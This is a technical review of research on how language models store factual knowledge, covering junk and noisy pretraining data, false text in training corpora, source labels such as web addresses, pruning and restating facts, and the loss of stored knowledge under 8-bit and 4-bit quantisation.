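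Shuffled pages still contain some useful information, which may explain why they improved the results. A page about France still contains the words "France" and "Paris" after shuffling, so a model can learn that they are related. Random strings contain no such information, yet they did less harm than shuffled pages in small models, and larger models trained with them did almost as well as without them. Adding a small amount of random strings, equal to 20 per cent of the sample, helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings discouraged the model from fitting its training text too closely, or that their word lengths and spaces resembled natural text.

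The random strings also contain little that a model could learn. Spelling out 10,000 such words takes less than 300,000 bits. Once a model has learned the words, it can't predict which comes next better than chance unless it memorises whole documents. In this respect, the strings are like the constantly repeated data about 1,000 people in the biography experiments, which did no harm either.

A model can keep junk from affecting its other predictions only if it can recognise the junk. At the first token of a page, it cannot tell whether the words will be in order. Mohri and colleagues tested this with a 330-million-parameter model trained on twice as much shuffled text as original text. Its average loss on web pages was lower than that of the model trained without junk, but its loss on the first token was not.

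### Why a larger network can keep good and bad data apart

To explain the effect of size, Mohri and colleagues analysed a very simple network, which multiplies its input by a single matrix. The rank of the matrix, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. The data come from k tasks, some useful and some junk, and task i makes up a share p_i of the examples. For an input X from task i, the correct output is

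Y = u_i (v_i · X) + noise

where v_i picks out the relevant feature of the input and u_i is the direction of the output. The crucial assumption is that inputs from different tasks point in perpendicular directions, so the network can always tell which task it is facing.

Putting all the tasks into one matrix, weighted by their frequency, gives a set of patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ (the matrix's singular values). The lowest squared error that a network of rank r can reach is

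σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ + the size of the noise

The proof first sets aside the noise, which is the same for every network. Because the inputs are perpendicular, fitting all the tasks at once is the same as approximating the combined matrix. By a standard theorem, the best approximation of rank r keeps the r strongest patterns and drops the rest. If r is at least ρ, the network drops nothing, so junk does no harm.

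Suppose a network trains on one useful task and one junk task, with equally strong signals and unrelated outputs, and the useful task supplies an eighth of the examples. The squared strengths of the useful and junk tasks are in the ratio 1 to 7. A rank-1 network learns only the junk task, so filtering out the junk would help it greatly, but filtering would make no difference to a rank-2 network because it learns both tasks perfectly.

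As in capacity allocation, a model that is too small stores whatever reduces its loss most. The result also fits the experiments, in which junk harmed small models but not large ones. But it concerns only the best possible network with unlimited data, so it cannot explain why facts take more exposures to learn when mixed with junk. Mohri and colleagues do point out that ordinary gradient-based training finds the best matrix in this setting if r is at least k.

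The assumption that inputs are perpendicular is also hard to meet. Each task needs at least one input direction of its own, so treating 100 million irrelevant people as separate tasks would require inputs of at least 100 million numbers. Real networks represent far more names than they have directions, so the names overlap. Nobody has looked inside the models trained on junk to see whether they handle the junk with separate components, so this explanation is still a conjecture for language models.

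### When would it be best not to filter at all?

Larger samples require much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues tested samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using only RefinedWeb for comparison. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the unfiltered text to beat the filtered version of the 670-million-token sample, three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model eventually did better with unfiltered text on the smallest sample, but the fitted curves predict that it never would on the largest.

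They then extrapolated these crossing points to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both extrapolations predict that unfiltered data becomes better than RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest training runs. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

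Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters and pass over the whole archive about 42 times. With the same number of operations but only four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

The two estimates agree well, but they come from the same measurements, so any error in those measurements would affect both. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text. Common Crawl as a whole has a higher proportion of duplicate pages than a small sample, and the runs included no mixture-of-experts models. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important at today's training budgets.

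### Random noise in the training data

Crawlers sometimes collect pages of gibberish, for instance when a program decodes characters wrongly. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, imitated such pages with random sequences of tokens. Most tokens were equally likely, but about 100 were more frequent, because some tokens are also more common in real gibberish. They added this noise to OpenWebText, a cleaned collection of about 8 billion tokens, so that it made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the data. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each mixture for 300,000 steps, or about 197 billion tokens.

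The loss on clean text was 0.2 per cent higher with 5 per cent noise than without noise, and about 1 per cent higher with 20 per cent noise. Part of this small difference arose because the models trained with noise processed less clean text in the same number of steps. In a check on models with 774 million parameters, the loss after 100,000 steps was 2.83 with 5 per cent noise and 2.82 without.

Ru and colleagues explain this by assuming that clean text and noise never share a context, so the model can always distinguish them. As in Gu and colleagues' theory, each kind of text then adds to the total loss in proportion to its share of the data. Random tokens are almost impossible to predict, so a model gains very little from training on them. Ru and colleagues prove that below a certain share of noise, the noise does not change which model is best. This threshold depends on how much accuracy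 on clean text a model must give up to predict the noise better, for which they rely partly on measurements of their own models. The loss on the noise did fall very slowly during training, as the explanation requires.

They also found that average loss could be misleading. A model trained with more predictable noise, concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, had a lower loss on clean text than one trained with ordinary random noise. But simple classifiers built on its internal features averaged 69.8 per cent accuracy on four tasks, compared with 71.1 per cent for the other model. More flexible classifiers showed no such drop, so the features may have contained the same information in a less accessible form.

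### Low-quality posts and reasoning

Low-quality text may also damage the skills of a model that has already been trained. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four existing chat models on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter/X posts, then briefly retrained them to follow instructions. In the main version of the test, the junk posts were short and popular, while the control posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts.

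An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 72.1 to 57.2 per cent as the share of junk in its training data rose from zero to 100 per cent. The model's most common fault was answering without reasoning first. Further instruction training, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk, still left the model about 17 percentage points below its original level.

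When the model answered the same questions without step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 46.2 to 41.6 per cent. This suggests that the posts changed how the model answers more than what it knows, although Xing and colleagues did not measure stored facts. Their experiment also included no useful text for the model to learn alongside the junk, so it has little bearing on knowledge capacity.

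### Why did irrelevant biographies do so much more harm?

Longer training reduced the harm in both the studies of web text and the biography experiments. The results differ on how much harm remains, perhaps mainly because the web studies measured average loss rather than stored facts. If the loss is 3 nats per token, a 0.2 per cent increase is less than 0.009 bits per token. A model would show about the same increase if it forgot an 8-bit fact, such as someone's university, at one token in every thousand and predicted everything else as well as before. Mohri and colleagues tested some of their models on easy questions about everyday situations and elementary science, but not on obscure facts.

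Gu and colleagues did count stored facts in models trained partly on web pages, and found that ordinary web text can prevent a small model from storing rare facts. It is unknown whether the large models that do well on unfiltered text store as many rare facts as they would if trained on filtered text.

The irrelevant text also differed in how easy it was to recognise. Random tokens look unlike the rest of the data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's irrelevant biographies resembled the useful ones and did much less harm once the useful ones carried a marker. The evidence that recognisability matters is weaker for web data. Mohri and colleagues suspect that shuffled pages hurt small models more than random strings did because shuffled pages are harder to tell from normal text, but the two also differ in content, which could also explain the result.

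Ru and colleagues' experiments with noise show that a large amount of unlearnable information need not do much damage. At 20 per cent, the noise contained roughly 30 billion bits, several times as much information as the attributes of all 100 million irrelevant people. It may have been less harmful because it was easy to recognise, but it also made up a much smaller share of the training text than the irrelevant biographies did. Text that is easy to recognise can still compete for capacity, as the web pages in Gu and colleagues' mixtures did even though they looked nothing like biographies.

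Another difference is the size of the model relative to its data. If the 670-million-token sample is about as hard to predict as the test text, it contains some 3 billion bits. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could hold nearly all of that, including the junk, while a 15-million-parameter model could hold less than 2 per cent. By contrast, the irrelevant biographies contained several times more information than the models could store. Mohri and colleagues varied model size and confirmed that it matters for average loss, but nobody has repeated the biography experiment with models large enough to hold all the irrelevant people.

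Not all formulas for the effect of data quality allow for this. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose

L = A / N^α + B / (D^β · Q^γ) + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, Q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. Size and quality appear in separate terms, so if one dataset gives a lower loss than another for a small model, it must do so for a large model too. The crossing points that Mohri and colleagues found contradict this, at least when models read the same text many times.

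Differences in the amount of computation explain some of the disagreement, because the 20-fold loss occurred in the shortest biography runs. But even the longest biography runs showed a roughly 2.6-fold loss, and the web studies found no lasting loss of that size in large models.

Finally, most of the supposed junk on the web contains something useful. Even pages that fail an English filter can apparently help a model predict English text, whereas a biography of an irrelevant person cannot help it learn where Anya studied. The benefit of the discarded pages may therefore hide some of the harm they do. Researchers could test this by inserting the same synthetic biographies into filtered and unfiltered web text, with the same number of exposures, and counting how many facts models of different sizes store.

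### False text is a different problem

Irrelevant text does not contradict the useful facts, so a model with enough capacity can learn both. False text gives a different answer to the same question, and although a larger model can store both answers, it still has to assign a probability to each.

Mohri and colleagues describe this with a model whose predictions simply match the proportions of answers in similar training examples. If a share P of the relevant text gives the correct answer, and a filter keeps a share t of the correct text and a share f of the false text, the correct share after filtering is

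P / [P + (1 − P) · f / t]

Suppose P is 80 per cent and the filter keeps half of the correct text but only a tenth of the false text. The correct share rises to about 95 per cent. A filter that removes both at the same rate leaves the correct share unchanged, and one that removes a larger fraction of the correct text than of the false text makes the model worse.

To estimate how common false text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions in four academic subjects and had a language model classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The other subjects had even lower proportions of contradicting documents, which suggests that false text is too rare to affect most answers to questions of this kind. The search covered only these four subjects and did not include topics on which misinformation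 is widespread.

Models sometimes favour correct solutions over wrong ones that appear equally often in the training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability shared among the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave it 59 per cent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage, even in models with 3 billion parameters. The exception was a type of false rule that changed only the first step of a calculation. Mistakes therefore partly cancel out when they are scattered, but not when many sources repeat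 the same false claim.

Even rare falsehoods can affect a model when little other text covers the same subject. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced or supplemented training text with medical misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them increased by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

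False training text can also affect a model that still answers direct questions correctly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then had them play a card game that depended on knowing capital cities. Even when a model named the right capital, its choice of card shifted towards the false answer. In another test, they used Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models did not reproduce the inflated number but still repeated the claim that people had been arrested for arson.

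## Can the loss be reduced while keeping the irrelevant text?

Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography recovered most of the knowledge that the model had lost to irrelevant biographies. Other researchers have attached web addresses to real pages, discarded some of the facts so that the rest appear more often, or restated facts in fewer words. All these methods keep the irrelevant text, but they differ in their drawbacks and in how well they have worked outside synthetic data.

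### A token that marks the useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the token in their mixture of one part useful biographies to seven parts irrelevant ones. At 100 exposures, it reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, as much as after clean training with 100 exposures. Without the token, they stored only about 0.77 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Some harm remained, because clean training with 300 exposures presumably stores more than 1 bit per parameter.

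The token contains no instruction and has no meaning to the model when training begins. But the people described after it appear repeatedly, while most of the others appear only once or twice. Storing the university of a person described after the token improves the model's predictions the next time that person appears, whereas storing anyone else's almost never helps.

Without the token, the model can tell useful biographies from irrelevant ones only by recognising the name. For 200,000 useful people, this requires storing about 9.6 bits per name, and until the model has done so it must treat every biography alike. With the token, it can learn to look up the person after the token and otherwise give every university on the list the same probability. If the lookup is inactive in irrelevant biographies, training on them should hardly change the weights that store useful facts. This would reduce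 the kind of interference that Huang and colleagues measured between common and rare tasks.

Nobody has tested this mechanism on biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much the models stored, but not how the token changed the updates from irrelevant text. They did find that the method still works if the token marks the irrelevant biographies instead, which suggests that the model only needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. A direct test would compare the direction of updates from useful and irrelevant biographies, with and without the token.

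*Physics of Language Models* concludes more broadly that models can identify knowledge-rich websites by themselves if every page begins with its domain name. The experiment only partly supports this, because it used a single token that the researchers placed on exactly the right text. A web corpus has a huge number of domains. Many contain both useful and useless pages, and most appear too rarely for a model to learn much about their value.

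### Web addresses in real training data

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added domain names to real web pages and trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on them. For the first 90 per cent of training, the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, came before the text of each page. The loss counted only the page's tokens, so the model had the name as context but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10 per cent, the researchers removed the names so that the model would also work without them.

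Trained with the addresses, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. They improved the average at all four model sizes and with three different web corpora, although each result comes from a single run.

The final phase without addresses was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 per cent when tested without them, compared with 55.7 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

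To test whether the meaning of the addresses mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from that domain. The average stayed at 56.7 per cent. A label therefore only has to mark which pages belong together, and doesn't have to be a meaningful word such as "wikipedia". With coarser labels, the average fell to 56.2 per cent when they kept only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", and to 56.4 per cent when they named only the most common 0.2 per cent of addresses.

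Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn which sources are most useful and concentrate on them, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed, or grouping may help it organise what it learns without ranking the sources. The results with random strings are consistent with both explanations, and Gao and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism.

The evidence that adding addresses increases factual knowledge is also weak, because none of the ten tests measures how many facts a model stores. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, comes closest. Adding addresses raised accuracy on MMLU only from 36.1 to 36.3 per cent, while training an ordinary model on 50 per cent more text raised it to 37.1 per cent. Much of the improvement in the average score came from a gain of 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

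### When labels fail to help

Later studies found that the benefit depends on which label is used and how the model is tested. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model given full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained without labels on 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format gave no such reduction, and adding a quality label to the address cancelled its benefit.

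Even the addresses helped only when each test question followed five worked examples. The average score was then 47.8 per cent with addresses and 46.7 without. When the examples were left out, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, which did not improve the average with or without the examples. They suggest that differences in the data, models and testing software may explain why their result differs from Gao and colleagues'.

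A follow-up study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that some labels had failed because they were too coarse. The original quality label had only three values, because the researchers had rounded a score and kept only the better pages. With one more digit of the same score, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion of ordinary training. Detailed descriptions of topic and format also helped, though less. Combining the address with the detailed quality score sped up early training but gave no advantage by the end.

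In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the dependence on worked examples. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. In half of the training strings, labels at the start revealed some or all of these choices. The models then had to complete new strings without labels.

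| Labels shown in training | Correct strings after 5 symbols | Correct strings after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 83% |

With a label j, a prompt x and a continuation y, the model's prediction can be written as

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

where the sum runs over all possible labels. The first factor is the prediction for a known label, and the second is the probability of each label given the prompt. Labelled text makes the first factor easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the second. A long prompt contains enough clues to infer the label, so the model does well. A short prompt does not, and the model fails. The average loss on unlabelled text was almost identical for all the models, so it gave no warning of this failure.

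This could be a problem for factual knowledge, because many factual questions are short. A question about Anya's birthday doesn't indicate which website reported it. If a model has learned to look up a fact only after a certain label, it may store the fact and still fail to produce it when the label is missing. But a name is a much more specific clue than the first few symbols of an artificial string, so the same failure may not occur with names. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of questions about different regions, trains models with and without source labels, and tests each model both with and without them. The same four-way comparison on tagged biographies would show how many facts a model can produce only after the tag.

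Developers have begun to use labels despite these uncertainties. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes putting labels for content type, language, domain and source before each training example. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict these labels. After that, the labels stayed in the input but the model was no longer trained to predict them, because the developers assumed that it had already learned to use them.

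### Discarding some facts to learn the rest

A label makes useful text easier to recognise but doesn't make any fact more frequent, so a fact below the threshold frequency still has to appear more often. Enlarging the fact-rich share of the training data would achieve this, but it would leave a smaller share for other text. Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1 per cent of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an open family of models, so even a tenfold increase would leave its share below 1 per cent.

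Gu and colleagues instead discarded a random part of the fact-rich data and repeated the rest more often, so that the fact-rich data's total share stayed the same. Keeping a fraction s of the people makes each remaining person appear 1/s times as often. The threshold theory predicts that the model will learn nothing until s is small enough for the remaining people to appear more often than the threshold.

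They tested this on a 410-million-parameter model that learned almost none of the facts when it trained on the full set of biographies.

| Share of biographies kept | Frequency of each remaining person | Accuracy | Share of the kept facts learned (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | near zero | near zero |
| 62.5% | 1.6 times | near zero | near zero |
| 56.25% | 1.78 times | 39.8% | 71% |
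| 50% | 2 times | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25% | 4 times | 23.5% | 94% |

The last column is based on the assumption that accuracy was measured over everyone in the original set, including the people whose biographies were discarded. This seems likely because otherwise the model would have done worst on the smallest set, even though it saw those people most often.

Discarding 44 per cent of the biographies gave the best result, but discarding 37.5 per cent brought almost no benefit. This abrupt change fits the theory well, but it makes the method risky, because keeping slightly too many facts may bring no gain and keeping too few removes facts that the model could have learned. The best share to discard also depends on the model's size, so it has to be estimated or found by trial.

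### Choosing which facts to discard

Random selection ignores how well the model is learning each fact. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) instead select training data by its loss, to limit the number of facts and make their frequencies more equal. In tests with partly synthetic data, this raised recall accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity.

They then trained a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text with annotated facts. With the selected data, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with ordinary training. This matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data. According to the plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the selection did not harm the model's general language abilities.

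The larger model had more than ten times as many parameters as the smaller one but learned only about 1.3 times as many facts from the full data. At 2 bits per parameter, it should have had far more room, so a likely explanation is that it saw many of the rarer facts too few times to learn them.

Ye and colleagues found that accuracy falls below the limit set by the model's capacity whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold. One possible explanation is that the model stores partial information about many facts instead of complete information about fewer. Suppose a model has room for half the information about which of 300 universities each person attended. If it stored the right university for half the people and nothing about the others, it would answer about 50 per cent of questions correctly. If it instead stored half the information about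 everyone, it would narrow each person's university to about 17 equally likely candidates and answer only 6 per cent correctly.

Both models hold the same number of bits and have the same average loss, so training does not favour the first. Removing half the people from the data makes the first model much more likely. Pruning can therefore increase the number of correct answers without increasing the number of stored bits. This distinction matters when comparing pruning with the source token, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured the token's benefit in bits.

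When some facts are much more common than others, pruning can also increase the number of bits of knowledge a model stores. Once the model has learned a common fact, it learns little from seeing it again, and replacing those repeats with exposures to rarer facts can bring the rarer facts above the threshold. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training fell further below the capacity limit when fact frequencies were uneven. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a theoretical paper on why models state false facts, treats their result and Gu and colleagues' thresholds as two examples of how training data determines what a model uses its limited capacity for.

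### Restating facts in fewer words

Gu and colleagues' second remedy keeps all the facts and adds short restatements of them to the original text, so the model sees each fact more often for the same number of tokens. With this change, the models learned 4 to 20 times as many facts from Wikipedia.

Anya's biography shows how such a gain can arise. Her name and the values of her attributes take up only 18 of its 54 words. If short versions containing just those words replace half of the biography text, the number of exposures changes by a factor of

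0.5 + 0.5 × 54/18 = 2

so each fact appears twice as often. By Gu and colleagues' formula, doubling the frequency of a fact helps about as much as making the model 1.7 times larger. If the fact was just below the threshold, this may be the difference between learning it and ignoring it. A gain of 20 times is less remarkable than it sounds, however, because a model below the threshold starts with very few facts.

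Keeping the original text alongside the short version is probably important, because models are poor at using facts they have seen in only one wording, and a list of values has even less variety than a fixed paragraph. The full text trains the model to use the same facts in ordinary sentences.

The method requires identifying the facts in a text and rewriting them. This is easy for synthetic biographies and fairly easy for the opening lines of encyclopedia articles, but much harder for facts scattered across a long page. A language model can do the rewriting, but it would have to process the whole fact-rich dataset, and its mistakes would be among the most frequently repeated statements in the training data.

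### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Token on useful text | Someone must identify the useful text | Stored bits, in synthetic biographies |
| Web addresses | The corpus must include addresses, and training needs some text without them | Average scores on general tests |
| Random discarding | The discarded facts, 44 per cent of them in the best run | Correct facts, in synthetic biographies mixed with web text |
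| Discarding by loss | The discarded facts | Correct facts about Wikipedia entities |
| Short restatements | Finding and rewriting the facts | Correct facts from Wikipedia |

Web addresses are the easiest labels to obtain because crawlers already record them. Gao and colleagues also had a language model write a topic of two or three words for every page. These topics worked about as well as the addresses, but generating them took some 1,500 hours of processor time, similar to training the 1.6-billion-parameter model itself. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues avoided labels altogether by placing the same five new tokens before every page and letting the model learn how to use them. This raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.1 per cent, less than the 47.7 per cent they measured with addresses.

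Adding a source token may not reduce every kind of loss. When irrelevant biographies look exactly like useful ones, a token gives the model information it would otherwise lack. Ordinary web pages look different from biographies, yet they kept Gu and colleagues' models from learning the useful facts. If the cause is competition for capacity, a token should help little in that mixture, because it changes neither the frequency of the facts nor the value of learning the web text. Discarding facts or restating them briefly does change the frequency. Adding Allen-Zhu and Li's token to the biographies in Gu and colleagues' mixture would test this prediction and show whether source labels can help a small model learn rare facts from real web data.

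## How much stored knowledge survives when a trained model is quantised?

Reducing a trained model's weights from 16 bits to 8 removes almost none of its factual knowledge. The evidence on 4 bits is mixed. Models filled with synthetic biographies lose roughly 65 to 93 per cent of their stored knowledge, whereas released models with several billion parameters still answer most of the factual questions they could answer before.

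### Rounding to nearest, GPTQ and AWQ

The simplest form of post-training quantisation is rounding to nearest, which uses evenly spaced values. At b bits, the spacing for a group of weights w is

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Suppose part of a network multiplies four inputs by the weights 0.70, 0.26, 0.26 and −0.04 and adds the results. At 4 bits, the available values are 0.1 apart, so the weights round to 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. If all four inputs equal 1, rounding changes the output from 1.18 to 1.3.

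| Original weight | Rounded to nearest | Rounded with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Output: 1.18 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

At 8 bits, the spacing is about 18 times finer and the output would be 1.1795.

Rounding to nearest treats each weight separately, so errors can add up, as the three errors of 0.04 do here. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. The last column of the table shows a simplified version. Rounding the first 0.26 up to 0.3 adds 0.04 to the output, so the method subtracts 0.04 from the next weight, which becomes 0.22 and rounds to 0.2. This is 0.02 too low, so the method adds 0.02 to the last weight, which becomes −0.02 and rounds to zero.

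This correction works only if the inputs tend to rise and fall together. GPTQ therefore runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to measure how the inputs to each layer vary. It then uses these measurements to spread each correction over all the remaining weights.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) uses calibration data to find the inputs that are usually large, because an error in a weight matters more when its input is large. It scales up the weights for those inputs before rounding and scales down the inputs to match. For example, rounding a weight of 0.26 to one decimal place gives 0.3, an error of 0.04. Doubling the weight first gives 0.52, which rounds to 0.5. Since AWQ also halves the input, the weight acts like 0.25, and the error falls to 0.01.

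One unusually large weight widens the spacing for every weight that shares its scale. If the largest weight in the example were 2.1, the spacing would be 0.3, and any weight smaller than 0.15 would become zero. Quantisation software therefore gives each small group of weights, often 64 or 128, its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

### Capacity at 8 and 4 bits

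An int8 weight can store at most 8 bits of information and an int4 weight at most 4. Both limits are above the 2 bits per parameter that well-trained models reach, so in principle either precision could hold all the knowledge stored in a 16-bit model.

Allen-Zhu and Li quantised the 16-bit models from their main experiments in *Physics of Language Models* with a standard GPTQ package, using 1,000 people's biographies as calibration data. At int8, the models kept their full capacity, even those that stored 2 bits per parameter. At int4, the most that any model stored fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

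A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge, so the hard limit cannot explain the loss at int4. More likely, training at 16 bits produces weights whose exact values matter, and the 4-bit grid is too coarse to reproduce them. GPTQ can round each weight to one of several nearby grid points, but it does not retrain the model to find weights that suit the grid.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that, in the datasets of random symbols, losses at 4 bits were much larger when the values were long or came from large sets of possible values. In an informal test, they also removed the last layer from models close to full capacity, and the models lost much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. This suggests that facts depend on many layers at once and that full models have little redundancy to absorb errors.

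### Should limited memory hold more parameters or more precise ones?

Rounding to 4 bits halves the size of an int8 model, so twice as many parameters fit in the same memory. Whether the larger model stores more knowledge depends on how much each parameter retains. The table applies the 2024 ratios to 7 GB of memory, or 56 billion bits, and leaves out the small amount of space the scales take up.

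| Precision | Parameters that fit | Bits of fact per parameter | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.5 billion | 2 | 7 billion bits |
| int8 | 7 billion | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| int4 | 14 billion | 0.7 | 9.8 billion bits |

Quantising from 16 bits to 8 doubles the knowledge that fits into the same memory. Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces it by 30 per cent, even though the int4 model has twice as many parameters and costs more to train. The int4 model would need to store 1 bit of knowledge per parameter to match the int8 model.

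These totals assume that ratios from models with at most 500 million parameters hold at 7 and 14 billion, and that the training data contains enough facts, repeated often enough, to fill either model. The totals also cover only facts, and a larger model may be better at reasoning or writing even if it stores fewer of them.

### A 2026 repetition with fuller models

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) compared several rounding methods on the same kind of biographies. Their main comparison used a GPT-2-style model with 27 million parameters, which they call the 25M model, trained for 1,000 exposures on biographies of 1.12 million people. The data contained 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than such a model can store. Before rounding, the model held 1.72 bits per parameter.

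| Method | int8 | int4 | int3 | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 1.710 | 0.136 | 0 | 0 |
| AWQ | 1.672 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| GPTQ | 1.674 | 0.142 | 0 | 0 |
| NF4 | not applicable | 0.174 | not applicable | not applicable |

NF4 is a 4-bit format whose 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. It did best of the four methods at 4 bits but kept only about 10 per cent of the model's knowledge. The other three kept 7 or 8 per cent. Training a model with 4-bit weights from the start preserved far more.

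The int8 results confirm the 2024 finding and show that even simple rounding is good enough at that precision. At int4, the new results are about a fifth of the earlier 0.7. At these ratios, the int4 model in the 7 GB example would hold only about 2 billion bits, compared with about 12 billion for the int8 model. On benchmarks of general accuracy, however, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found in 2023 that lower precision stopped being worthwhile for a given amount of memory only at 3 bits, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar note.

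### Why was the loss at 4 bits so much larger in 2026?

Part of the gap may arise because 0.7 is the highest ratio among many models, while the 2026 figures describe one model size with one amount of data. Allen-Zhu and Li varied both, so the model that kept 0.7 bits per parameter may have had spare capacity before quantisation. If it had stored only 1 bit per parameter, it would have kept 70 per cent of its knowledge, whereas a full model that fell from 2 bits to 0.7 would have kept 35 per cent.

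The 2026 model had no spare capacity. Its training data contained 2.25 bits per parameter and it stored only 1.72, so it must have learned many facts only partly. When the right answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one, a small rounding error can change the model's answer. This would explain why fuller models lose more, but it remains a hypothesis. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained 25M-parameter models on only 371,000 people, and rounding those models in the same way would test the hypothesis directly.

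The software also differed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar wrote their own version of GPTQ, which beat rounding to nearest by only 0.006 bits per parameter at int4. That is a surprisingly small gain for a method designed to reduce rounding errors, so a weak implementation could be part of the reason. The calibration data probably isn't, because the share of knowledge retained changed by less than 0.03 when they replaced it with other biographies, training text or random tokens.

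The two studies may also have rounded different parts of the model. The package used in the 2024 study normally leaves the embedding table and the output layer at 16 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar say their grid is identical to the one in their low-precision training runs, which keep both parts at 4 bits.

Rounding the output layer could do unusual damage because of one attribute, the month of birth. The 16-bit model predicted the month no better than chance, yet the scores it computed at the positions of the birth date reached almost 1,900 in size. A model turns the differences between such scores into probabilities, and a difference of 10 makes one option 22,000 times as likely as another. An error of 1 per cent in a score of 1,900 could therefore make the model give almost all the probability to the wrong month, a loss of about 27 bits. A person's attributes contain only 48 bits in total,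 so mistakes about the month could cancel out much of the model's remaining knowledge of the other attributes.

This matters especially for the zeros in the table. Paudel and Sheshappanavar add up the bits for all the attributes and replace a negative total with zero, so a score of zero does not prove that the model has lost every fact. For models that failed during low-precision training, they also report a score that replaces negative values with zero for each attribute separately. The same breakdown for the rounded models would show whether the month causes their zero scores.

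### Factual recall in released models

Released models lose much less knowledge when quantised. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with GPTQ, AWQ and the quantisation software bitsandbytes. One test measured recall of single facts, such as the name of someone's father or the continent where a landmark stands. The 8-bit models did about as well as the originals. All the 4-bit versions did worse, and the smaller Qwen model lost more than the larger one. Losses also tended to be greater for kinds of facts on which the original model was unreliable.

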